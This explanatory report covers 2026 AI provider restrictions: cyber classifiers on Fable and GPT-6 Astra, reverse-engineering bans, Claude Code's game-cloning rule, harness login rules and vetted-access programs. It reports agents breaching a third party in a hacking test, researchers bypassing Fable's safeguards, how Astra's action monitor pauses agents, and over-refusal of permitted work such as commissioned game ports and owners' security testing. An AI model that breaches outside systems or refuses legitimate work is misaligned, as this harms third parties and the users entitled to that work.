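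An agent can also cause a security breach without a malicious user. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, compromised a third party's systems in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company had turned off its production safeguards for the test. OpenAI believes they would have prevented the incident.

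### How Fable's security filter changed

The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's launch filter for Fable 5 covered reconnaissance and the discovery of flaws as well as exploits. Security researchers complained that it also caught harmless requests. According to SC Media, one of them, Matt Suiche, said that even asking the model to "write secure code" triggered the filter.

In July Anthropic published the four categories it trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish. They include penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to test its defenses.

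| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, evading antivirus software, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
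| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, fixing known flaws, reverse engineering malware | Allow |

By this standard, the block that Suiche described was a mistake.

The rule on finding flaws was difficult to apply because nobody knows how hard a flaw is to find until someone has found it. If a developer asks Fable to check a file for security problems, a classifier can't predict whether the file contains a common mistake or one that only a top specialist would notice.

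The rule also depends on what other models can do. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find it before then would have given attackers something new, but every scanner now detects it, so attackers would gain nothing from a model that finds it today.

The same question came up in the dispute that took Fable 5 offline in June. Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 users therefore lost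 help with some work that much weaker models could do.

Anthropic dropped the distinction between easy and hard flaws when it allowed Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities. It still redirects exploit writing, penetration testing and scanning binaries for vulnerabilities to Opus models. A binary is a compiled program, which a computer can run but people can't easily read. Developers usually have the source code of their own software, so someone who searches a binary for flaws is more likely to be examining another company's product.

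The new rule is easier to apply because a classifier only has to recognize the type of work, not estimate how well hidden a flaw is.

### Testing one's own website

A developer who runs a photo-sharing website might ask a coding agent whether a malformed image could crash it. Anthropic's usage policy permits every stage of this work, as long as it is legal, because the developer owns the site, but Fable's classifiers reroute some of it to Opus.

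| Stage | Fable 5, July 2026 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Search the source code for flaws | Allowed or rerouted, depending on the flaw and the safety margin | Allowed |
| Create an image that exploits the flaw | Rerouted | Rerouted |
| Try to break into a test copy of the site | Rerouted | Rerouted |
| Search a compiled image library for flaws | No separate rule | Rerouted |
| Fix the flaw | Allowed | Allowed |
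| Install the fixed version | Allowed | Allowed |

Rerouting may not help much in the middle of this process. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* listed exploiting vulnerabilities among the activities that the company's classifiers block by default on those models, so a request for an exploit could go from Fable to Opus and be blocked there too. Since October, Anthropic has told users of all its generally available models that they can find vulnerabilities in their own source code and patch known ones, but that the classifiers may interrupt exploit validation.

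A developer can get a list of suspected flaws and a patch for each from a coding agent, but may not get proof that any of them is real. If the agent reports 20 problems, an exploit is often the quickest way to tell which ones matter. Without one, the developer has to test them by hand or fix all 20.

Programmers also like to keep an input that once caused a failure and rerun it after each change, in case the flaw comes back. A classifier may misclassify writing that test as writing an exploit.

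OpenAI's usage policies don't forbid any of these stages either, since nobody else's system is involved. The company's launch posts for GPT-6 Astra describe limits on "advanced cybersecurity workflows" without dividing the work into stages, so a developer who starts with a code review can't know in advance when Codex will stop helping.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical rating

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. It was the company's first model to be rated Critical for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's system for classifying dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions:

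- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI based the rating on benchmarks and expert-led tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into exploits. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In another test, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser when the browser opened a web page.

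Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its strongest model in cybersecurity up to that point, but put it in the lower risk category of its own framework. The two companies use different scales, so their ratings don't show which model is more dangerous.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It trained the model to refuse more requests, added to the classifiers that screen its use, and limited advanced security work to a small group of testers, with wider access for approved defenders to follow. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't include any additional requests the classifiers would have blocked.

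That result doesn't show how often Astra turns away legitimate security work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported fewer unnecessary refusals of harmless requests in general, but two days earlier the company had warned that the safeguards would initially cause more friction than it wanted. Axios quoted OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin as saying that the same capabilities would help defenders but could make attackers more effective without the right safeguards.

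Astra refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. The launch posts don't explain how OpenAI decides which accounts are higher risk. If the company misclassifies an honest developer's account, that developer could receive more refusals than a colleague who sends the same prompts.

A separate monitor looks for signs that the agent is doing something unauthorized, whatever the user's intentions. It checks the model's reasoning and actions whenever Astra uses tools. If an action looks suspicious, ChatGPT and Codex users may have to review it before the agent can continue, while on the API the task stops. OpenAI warned that mistakes could affect long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to security, so a developer who leaves Codex running overnight may find that it stopped early.

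OpenAI tested Astra on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting targets placed in the surrounding security infrastructure. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This suggests that real misconduct should be rare in such situations, so most of the monitor's pauses could be false alarms, as with any filter for rare events.

### Codex bans and blocked decompilation

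In the fall of 2026, people began using coding agents to reverse engineer devices they owned. Reverse engineering means working out how a finished product functions without its original designs. With software, it often involves decompiling, which turns a compiled program back into something like source code. A tool called Reverse Engineer Anything made reverse engineering with an agent much easier. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, described people putting new operating systems on smart TVs and reviving gadgets that the manufacturers had abandoned.

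Users then began to report refusals, warnings and bans. Most of the dates below come from *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (VPNLab.io editorial team, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| October 12 | A user loses a four-year-old OpenAI account after trying Reverse Engineer Anything with Codex | User's report |
| October 23 | A user known as log4j loses an account after using Codex to reverse engineer Samsung TVs | User's report |
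| October 26 | An OpenAI engineer calls the blocks "mostly accidental" | Public post on X |
| Late October to early November | Claude Code refuses to decompile programs | Several users' reports |
| November 2 | A developer gets a "Cyber Abuse" warning after having Codex review the developer's own code | User's report |
| November 20 | OpenAI's new usage policies take effect with the same wording on cyber abuse | Published policy |

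The engineer, Tarun Gogineni, wrote that "there is no prohibition against reverse engineering with codex" and that a fix was on the way. This is one employee's post, not a formal policy, but it is consistent with the usage policies, which don't mention reverse engineering of devices or software in general. His word "mostly" leaves open the possibility that some blocks were deliberate.

The users' claims are harder to check. Log4j said that the ban had cost about $500 and that the account had been used only for local reverse engineering, never to search for vulnerabilities. OpenAI's records could confirm or contradict this, but the public has only Log4j's version. Still, given Gogineni's statement, at least some of the complaints were probably justified. The warning on November 2 came a week after he promised a fix, so the problem may not have been solved by then.

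VPNLab.io reported on November 10 that OpenAI had not disclosed how many accounts were affected or whether the banned users would get them back.

Anthropic users reported refusals but no bans. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* suggested that the refusals might be linked to a new rule against copying games. The security researcher Matt Brown gave a reason to doubt this link. He said every reverse-engineering block he had seen was in the "cyber" category, which is also the name Anthropic's API gives to its security filter.

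Anthropic's published categories may explain this. Someone who wants to remove advertising from a TV has to have the agent examine compiled software, and the early steps may look the same as a search for vulnerabilities in a binary. Anthropic's guidance on related work has also been inconsistent. In July Anthropic listed reverse engineering malware as benign, but since October it has warned that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis.

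Anthropic's usage policy is also unclear about whether owners may modify their devices. The exemption for research on "systems you own or operate" seems to cover a user's own TV. But the exemption requires users to follow the law, and US copyright law restricts breaking digital locks, with exceptions for some repairs and security research. The policy also forbids circumventing the terms of "other platforms or services," and a manufacturer's software license may prohibit reverse engineering.

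Koebler argued that AI companies were protecting other large companies from their own customers. Brown thought the AI companies were under pressure not to help criminal hackers and had set their filters too strictly. Brown's explanation fits the evidence on the Codex bans better, since OpenAI's engineer disowned the blocks. Koebler also pointed to the closure of Decomp.wtf, a tool for decompiling games, but VPNLab.io reported that the tool's author had closed it because the decompilation community objected.

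Brown said he was buying hardware to run models himself because the large companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model."

### Claude Code's rule against recreating games

Koebler's argument is more convincing for games, where the restriction protects the owners of existing titles. Parreno (2026), in *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations*, reproduced the rule from a user's post on X. The user said that around October 27, Anthropic's servers began sending Claude Code an instruction that read in part, "Don't build a recreation of a specific existing game." Renaming the game made no difference. The instruction allowed original games, games in an established genre, and games based on the user's own designs and assets.

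Anthropic has confirmed the limit on recreating games, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*, which attributed the reports of blocked reverse engineering to users. Unlike the security filter, the game rule is something Anthropic adds to the model's instructions, so Claude itself must judge whether a project is a copy. Anthropic's July description of its cyber classifiers put game modding outside their scope.

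Developers objected that the rule also stopped legitimate work. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the rule blocked commissioned projects and had no exemption for them. A studio hired to rebuild a publisher's old game for a new console is recreating a specific existing game with the owner's permission, but the exception for the user's own designs may not help because the designs belong to the publisher. *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update* (Leong, 2026) described legitimate developers as furious.

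According to *Claude Code Now Blocks Replication of Existing Games* (Blake, 2026), Anthropic's Addy Osmani acknowledged that the restriction had blocked legitimate tasks, including security research, and asked for reports of mistakes. If that account is right, the rule affected work well beyond games and may have caused some of the refusals of reverse engineering.

The reasons given for the rule come mainly from reporters. Tom's Hardware thought it was meant to limit a flood of cloned games, noting that scammers had threatened to turn developers' demos into complete games before the originals came out. Blake connected it with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That settlement concerned pirated books, so it explains why the company might be cautious about copyright but not why it singled out games. Anthropic's usage policy already banned infringing others' intellectual property,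 which covers unauthorized clones but not clones the owner has ordered.

Anthropic later relaxed the rule. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban*, Claude now offers to build an original game in the same genre. That may satisfy a hobbyist who wants something like a favorite old game, but it doesn't help a studio contracted to rebuild a specific game.

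## Rules on which coding tools and customers may connect

The limits on hacking and copied games depend on what a developer asks an agent to do. Providers also reject harmless requests because of the program that sent them or the company the sender works for. Most disputes about outside programs arise from the difference between a subscription and the API.

### Flat prices and metered prices

Claude subscribers pay a flat monthly price, while API customers pay by the token. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's *Plans & pricing* listed Pro at $20 a month, Max at $100 and Ultra at $200. Max allows five times as much use per week as Pro, and Ultra allows ten times as much as Pro.

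Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* explains that prompt caching makes it cheap for a harness to resend the conversation, but only if each request starts with exactly the same tokens as the one before. If a harness changes something near the start, the servers have to process everything after it again. A harness that put the current time at the top of its instructions would cause this on every request.

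Suppose an agent running on Opus 5.5 makes 100 requests in a session. The first contains 20,000 input tokens and each later one is 2,000 tokens longer, so the last contains 218,000 and the total is 11.9 million. The model writes 500 tokens in each reply. Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens for ordinary input, $5 for writing text into the cache, $0.20 for reading it back and $20 for output.

| | Caching works | Caching fails |
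|---|---|---|
| New text written to the cache (218,000 tokens) | $1.09 | – |
| Old text read from the cache (11.68 million tokens) | $2.34 | – |
| Input at the ordinary price (11.9 million tokens) | – | $47.60 |
| Output (50,000 tokens) | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| **One session** | **$4.43** | **$48.60** |
| **40 sessions a month** | **$177** | **$1,944** |

A developer who ran two such sessions every working day would use $177 worth of tokens with good caching, more than the price of Max and a little less than the price of Ultra. Without caching, the same work would cost almost ten times the price of Ultra.

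Real use of Claude Code falls in a similar range. Anthropic said in August 2026 that businesses paying by the token spend an average of $150 to $250 per developer per month. At API prices, even an average professional's use of the official tool therefore costs more than a Max subscription.

These figures are prices. Anthropic doesn't publish its costs, and a subscriber who uses $1,000 worth of tokens for $200 may cost the company much less than $1,000.

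The usage limits also cap the possible loss. If they tracked computing costs exactly, a wasteful harness would reach the limit sooner, and its user would bear the consequences. But a flat price often works because many customers use less than their full allowance. A programmer stops work in the evening, while an unattended agent can run all night and use up the allowance every week. If enough subscribers run such agents, the plans can lose money even though nobody exceeds a limit.

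### From the January block to the October credits

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, used to let people log in with a Claude subscription through OAuth, which gives a program a token to act for the user. OpenCode identified itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. Anthropic's consumer terms in force since October 2025 already prohibited automated access without an API key or the company's explicit permission.

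Anthropic began blocking these logins without notice on January 9, 2026, at about 2:20 a.m. UTC, according to *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a blog post by a developer who kept OpenCode as a backup. Users of OpenCode, Cline, RooCode and other tools got an error saying their login was "only authorized for use with Claude Code."

Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, confirmed that Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards against programs "spoofing the Claude Code harness," VentureBeat reported. The change also automatically banned some users' accounts. Anthropic acknowledged the mistake and was reversing the bans.

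People could still use Claude in OpenCode by paying API prices, but they lost the discount. OpenCode's developers soon launched OpenCode Black, a $200 monthly plan that reportedly used Claude through a business API connection. David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called Anthropic's move "very customer hostile." Another developer, known as banteg, thought it was gentle, since Anthropic could have closed users' accounts or billed them at API prices for past use.

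Anthropic later put more specific rules on its legal page for Claude Code. It reserves subscription logins for its own applications, forbids outside developers to collect or store Claude credentials or session tokens, and requires every sign-in to go through its own system. The advertised usage limits assume "ordinary, individual usage" of Claude Code and the Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents.

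The company then changed how subscribers pay for outside tools several times.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| January 9 | Anthropic blocks subscription logins from several outside harnesses |
| April 4 | Outside harnesses, starting with OpenClaw, no longer count toward subscription limits, and users pay for them separately |
| May | Anthropic announces a separate monthly credit for outside harnesses, scripts and the Agent SDK |
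| June 15 | Anthropic pauses the May plan on the day it was due to start |
| October 7 | Max, Ultra and Team subscribers get monthly API credits in addition to their usual limits |

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that users can control through chat services such as Discord and Telegram. Anthropic told a Team customer that the April policy would extend to all third-party harnesses, according to an email reproduced in *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*. To soften the change, Anthropic offered subscribers a one-time credit equal to their monthly price, TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) reported.

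VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying that the outside services were "really hard for us to do sustainably" because they bypassed Anthropic's caching. The May plan it reports on would have given individual subscribers a monthly credit of $20 to $200 to spend at API prices. The credit would also have replaced the subscription allowance for "claude -p", a command that runs Claude Code without a person at the keyboard. Theo Browne, whose team makes the coding app T3 Code, warned that people who used such apps with a Claude subscription would get 25 times less out of it.

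When Anthropic paused the plan in June, its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* said that third-party apps still drew on subscription limits. This seems to conflict with the April policy. Three weeks later, the outside harness Pi still showed Claude subscribers a warning that Anthropic would bill them per token, according to Invidious Musings' *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026). The June notice may have meant apps built on the Agent SDK, while Pi used the Claude login directly. Anthropic's October update says that the Agent SDK and "claude -p" still count toward the limits, but doesn't mention third-party apps.

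An API key is the clearest way to connect an outside harness, and the October credits pay for some of this use. According to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*, the credits cover the API but not interactive Claude Code, and expire at the end of each billing cycle. Pro subscribers don't get them. The $100 credit on Max would cover about 22 sessions like the example above, or two if caching failed.

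Another option is an app that controls Claude Code instead of replacing it. In nurguteszeug's *T3 Code* (2026), a developer who prefers Pi described using T3 Code for Claude because they could lose their account by using the workarounds for Pi. The developer called that "a silly trade" for a few cheaper agent runs.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI was more welcoming to OpenCode. According to VentureBeat, OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, said in January that the two companies would work together to let Codex subscribers use their plans directly in OpenCode. His announcement covered only OpenCode, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI permits every outside tool to do the same.

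It was also good business for OpenAI, because Anthropic had just given OpenCode's users a reason to look for another model. OpenAI's newer approval rule is aimed at companies that give others access to its models, not at people who use their own subscription in a program on their own computer.

An outside app can at least control Google's own coding agent, Antigravity. T3 Code includes it among the agents that users can run on their own subscriptions. Antigravity still does the work, so the arrangement resembles running Claude Code inside T3 Code. This gives little indication of whether Google would accept a harness that replaced Antigravity but kept the subscription login.

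### Offering Claude Code inside another product

Many companies would rather offer their customers Claude Code than build a harness. A business that rents out online programming workspaces, for instance, might want to preinstall it on each one. Anthropic allows this if the company accepts the commercial terms, leaves the program unmodified, and keeps every sign-in method available. The company therefore can't hide the subscription login to steer people toward API keys.

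Each customer has to sign in and pay separately, so the workspace company can't include Claude in its own monthly price. To do that, it would need a separate agreement with Anthropic or its own agent built on the API.

Employers have more freedom with their own staff. A company can put its API key on its programmers' machines and pay for everything they use, provided it doesn't resell the access.

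The workspace company may state in plain text that its product runs Claude Code, but it can't put the Claude Code name in its product's name or use the logo without written permission.

These conditions prevent a company from buying a few subscriptions and splitting them among hundreds of customers. They also mean that Anthropic or its cloud partners bill the customers directly, so the workspace company earns nothing from its customers' use of Claude.

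### Rival companies and their suppliers

In the same week as the January block, developers at Elon Musk's AI company xAI found that Claude no longer worked in Cursor. Co-founder Tony Wu told staff that, according to Cursor, this was "a new policy Anthropic is enforcing for all its major competitors." VentureBeat, citing the journalist Kylie Robison, reported that xAI had been using Claude through Cursor to speed up its own development. If so, xAI probably breached Anthropic's competing-use clause.

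The case shows that a company can lose access to a model even if it buys that access through another company. Requests from Cursor's users normally arrive under Cursor's account, so Anthropic probably needed Cursor's help to identify xAI's staff.

Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access in August 2025. Wired's sources said that OpenAI had been using Claude to benchmark its own models and test the safety of their responses. An Anthropic spokesperson instead pointed to the use of Claude's coding tools by OpenAI's technical staff. Anthropic told Wired that OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

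Windsurf, a coding-tool company, sold access to Claude as part of its product. In June 2025, it said Anthropic had given it less than a week's notice before cutting nearly all of its direct capacity for the Claude 3 models. At the time, news outlets were reporting that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, a deal that later fell through.

Windsurf's customers had broken no rule, but free users lost direct access to Claude because of a dispute they weren't part of. People could still connect their own API keys. Windsurf promoted Gemini as an alternative and restored access for paying users some weeks later.

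Anthropic's standard commercial terms require 30 days' notice when Anthropic ends a contract, but not when it cuts a customer's capacity, so the requirement might not help a company in Windsurf's position.

These decisions can change with the companies' interests. By May 2026, four months after the xAI block, Anthropic had access to Colossus 1, an xAI-built data center with more than 220,000 AI chips.

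### Exclusions by country and owner

Anthropic's consumer terms limit Claude to supported regions and forbid use that violates export laws. OpenAI and Google also publish lists of supported countries. Location is an imperfect test because a company in an excluded country can set up a subsidiary elsewhere.

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its regional limits to ownership. It excludes any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in unsupported regions such as China. A European game studio with a Chinese firm as its majority owner can't be a customer, even if all its programmers live in Europe and its work has no military use. If the same firm owned 40%, this rule wouldn't exclude the studio, although a 40% owner can have a lot of influence.

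Anthropic gave national security as the main reason. It argued that authorities in countries like China can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever those companies operate. It also said such companies could use Claude for military purposes or to develop rival models.

Anthropic loses paying customers because of the exclusion, most of whom would never have trained a model. This makes the exclusion harder to dismiss as a commercial tactic than the block on xAI, though it also keeps Claude away from some of Anthropic's competitors. It works best on companies that are honest about who owns them, but the laboratories that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude allegedly gained access through fraudulent accounts.

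### Safety reasons and business reasons

Anthropic lets an outside harness connect with an API key but not with a subscription login. A good reason for the harness rules has to explain this difference.

Support problems are a weak explanation for Anthropic's ban on subscription logins in outside tools. Shihipar said in January that unauthorized harnesses caused bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic couldn't properly diagnose, and users often blame the model when an outside tool fails. But a bug in OpenCode is no easier to diagnose when the user pays by the token. Anthropic could also allow these logins without offering support for the tools.

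Cost is a better explanation, because API customers pay for whatever their harness wastes. But the gap between subscription and API prices also applies to Claude Code, the official tool. A Hacker News commenter quoted by VentureBeat said it was easy to use more than $1,000 worth of tokens in a month of Claude Code. The tool can also run scheduled tasks unattended, and Anthropic says that teams of Claude Code agents can use about seven times as many tokens as a standard session.

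A well-designed third-party harness might cost Anthropic no more to serve than Claude Code does, but its users can't rely on getting the subscription price. If waste were the only problem, Anthropic could open subscriptions to any harness that reused the cache well.

Abuse detection and account security concern safety in the everyday sense of preventing fraud and theft. A program that pretends to be Claude Code makes Anthropic's records less reliable, which could help someone running many fake accounts. This is a good reason to ban impersonation, but not to ban a harness that identifies itself honestly.

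The ban on collecting logins is easier to justify on security grounds. If a company stored thousands of customers' session tokens, a single break-in could expose all those accounts. The risk is smaller when a harness runs on the developer's own computer and never sends the token to the harness's maker.

The harness rules do little to prevent dangerous uses of the model. Anthropic's safety classifiers run on its servers, so they can check a request from OpenCode as easily as one from Claude Code. Anthropic also lets outside harnesses connect through the API, which it would have little reason to do if they made Claude dangerous.

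Critics think Anthropic is protecting its own product. OpenClaw's creator, who had joined Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, wrote in April that Anthropic first copied popular features into its closed harness and then locked out the open-source one, according to TechDefused's *Anthropic cuts off Claude Code subscribers from third-party AI agents*. Invidious Musings, a blogger who prefers OpenCode's interface, argued that Anthropic can let Claude Code fall behind other harnesses because subscribers can't use their plans elsewhere.

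The rules favor Claude Code, whether or not Anthropic intended this. A rival harness has to be good enough to justify API prices, while Claude Code is included in the subscription. The October credits reduce this advantage for Max and Ultra subscribers, who can spend them in a competitor's tool.

In October, Anthropic dropped the five-hour usage limit for verified Ultra subscribers but kept the weekly limit, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Those subscribers can now use their weekly allowance as fast as they like, but the login rule still applies to outside harnesses, even when Anthropic knows who is using them.

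## Exceptions for vetted users and the position of independent researchers

Anthropic and OpenAI also relax their security filters for people and organizations they have verified, and both have begun to do the same for biology. No provider appears to offer a comparable exception for machine-learning or AI safety research.

### Anthropic's security programs

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview through a program called Project Glasswing. The US government has also influenced who gets these models. When it partly lifted its June order, it first let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 trusted US organizations.

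Any customer on a paid plan can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. At first the program had one tier and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), a September email to the firm Fintable, lists basic penetration testing, red teaming (simulated attacks) and bug bounty work as activities that Claude would no longer block by default. In October Anthropic split the program into three tiers and added Mythos models.

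| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
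| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Individuals prove who they are with a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organizations supply their registration details, and all applicants describe their security work. Red Team Access requires more evidence. A small testing firm can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs two testers with recognized certificates and can show recent work for a client.

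Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. Glasswing members are moving to this tier and don't need new approval for current models.

Approval changes only the security filters. Denial-of-service attacks, extortion and several other activities remain forbidden in every tier, and the classifiers may still block permitted work by mistake. The developer with the photo-sharing website could apply for Defense Access to find out which suspected flaws are real. But breaking into a test copy of the site is penetration testing, which requires Red Team Access, and individuals can't apply for that tier.

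By default, Anthropic retains participants' data to look for misuse, and people review activity that automated checks have flagged. The company can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees violations of its policies.

Participants also have to protect their accounts, because anyone who stole a login would also get the relaxed filters. Defense Access currently accepts API keys that expire within seven days, but on December 15 it will stop accepting any API keys. Developers who connect a harness with an API key will have to switch to a system that issues short-lived credentials.

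### OpenAI's Daybreak

In April 2026, OpenAI announced plans to extend its Trusted Access for Cyber program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described a shift from restricting what models can do toward verifying who uses them. In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for penetration testing and exploit development. Daybreak Red includes models trained for security.

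Blue makes almost no difference to how often OpenAI's models complete requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or linking several exploits together, according to figures in the company's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
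| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The results differ so much because Blue removes the filters around the model but not the refusals it learned in training. OpenAI had to train a separate model to remove most of those refusals. The test provides little evidence about ordinary defensive work, where Blue may help much more. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from several companies' leading models.

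GPT-5.6-Cyber, the more permissive model, did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing reports about them. OpenAI attributed this to its shorter, less detailed reports.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and own a hardware security key, a small device that confirms a login. According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna but not on GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. An independent security researcher therefore can't get relaxed limits on OpenAI's strongest models.

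Anthropic is more generous in this respect, since an individual with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2. However, Mythos use costs extra on a Pro plan.

OpenAI also limits Daybreak to internal work and refers firms to a partner program if they want to serve customers. In Codex, approved developers get the standard safeguards until they turn on the setting that reduces refusals.

### The routes for biology

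Anthropic had already exempted some users from an earlier set of classifiers. It vetted those users by hand, checking whether their organizations were legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a broad biology filter, it promised trusted access for professional researchers.

That route is now the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic says gives life science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. The company worked with the US government to develop its access program for Mythos's advanced biology capabilities.

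OpenAI grants trusted access for biology research only to organizations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for proof of identity and affiliation, and for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The contract limits the organization to the uses it described. The organization must also name someone to oversee the access and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

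Those conditions suit a university or drug company with a compliance office. A two-person biotech startup could sign the same terms, but one founder would have to monitor the other.

OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program covers select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. It lets models give more detail on dual-use subjects but still blocks answers associated with weapons. Researchers request an application through their OpenAI account representative, and an unaffiliated scientist is unlikely to have one.

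### No equivalent for AI research

If Fable's filter on frontier model development keeps blocking a researcher, they can't apply for an exemption in the same way, because the Cyber Verification Program leaves that filter in place. Anthropic says on its help page about blocked requests that it plans to consider wider access only for cyberdefense and biology.

Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes a program that gives free API credits to people working on AI safety and alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. The credits help a researcher who can't afford to send 100,000 test prompts, but the filters could still block some of them.

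Anthropic has arranged access for safety researchers in select cases since 2022, according to its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*. It also engages outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, and gives some of them versions of its models without the usual harmlessness training. These arrangements depend on the company's choice of evaluators, and they don't give other researchers a published standard to meet or a deadline by which the company must answer them.

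The gap matters less at OpenAI, which has not announced a similar filter.

Verification would also be harder to design for machine learning than for security testing. A security tester can show a certificate and the system owner's permission, which help distinguish the tester from a criminal. An engineer at a rival AI laboratory, whom the filter is meant to stop, would pass checks on identity, employer and qualifications.

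Anthropic could exempt researchers whose academic affiliation it has verified, but a university group might publish training software that rivals then use. A narrower exemption for a named project might work better. For example, Anthropic could approve a study of how models represent deception without approving help with large training runs. It would still need staff who could tell these two kinds of work apart.

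### Individual reports and Anthropic's refusal test

Many safety researchers couldn't tell whether the June filter covered their work. Interpretability research examines the calculations inside a model, often with code that resembles ordinary training code. Other researchers change how a model learns in order to make it safer, and this work is even closer to frontier model development. The day after Fable 5's launch, one researcher said that friends in these fields were unsure whether the filter applied to them and were very hesitant to use the model.

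They were reacting to the hidden safeguards. Even after the filter became visible, researchers had to try a task to find out whether the filter would catch it.

One user later reported being switched from Fable to Opus 4.8 during work on a published machine-learning preprint. The user had asked Fable to analyze possibly incorrect mathematics in the paper and try to fix it. Checking a public paper is very different from building training infrastructure, so the switch was probably a mistake. The user thought the work was still of high quality and wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice.

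Reports like these show the kinds of work that the filter can disrupt, but not how often it does so.

Anthropic ran a related test before the launch, described in Section 6.3.4 of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic gave its models single requests for coding help with a clear AI safety purpose and measured how often they refused. Mythos 5 refused less often than any other Claude model tested so far. Fable 5 refused slightly more often than Mythos 5, but less often than the older models. The system card gives the rates only in a chart.

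This result is good evidence that the model itself will help with safety research, but weak evidence about the filter. Anthropic published it on June 9, when the safeguards on frontier model development weakened answers without refusing. A test that counts refusals could have missed the weakened answers completely. The corrections of June 11 describe the new visible filter but don't mention rerunning the test.

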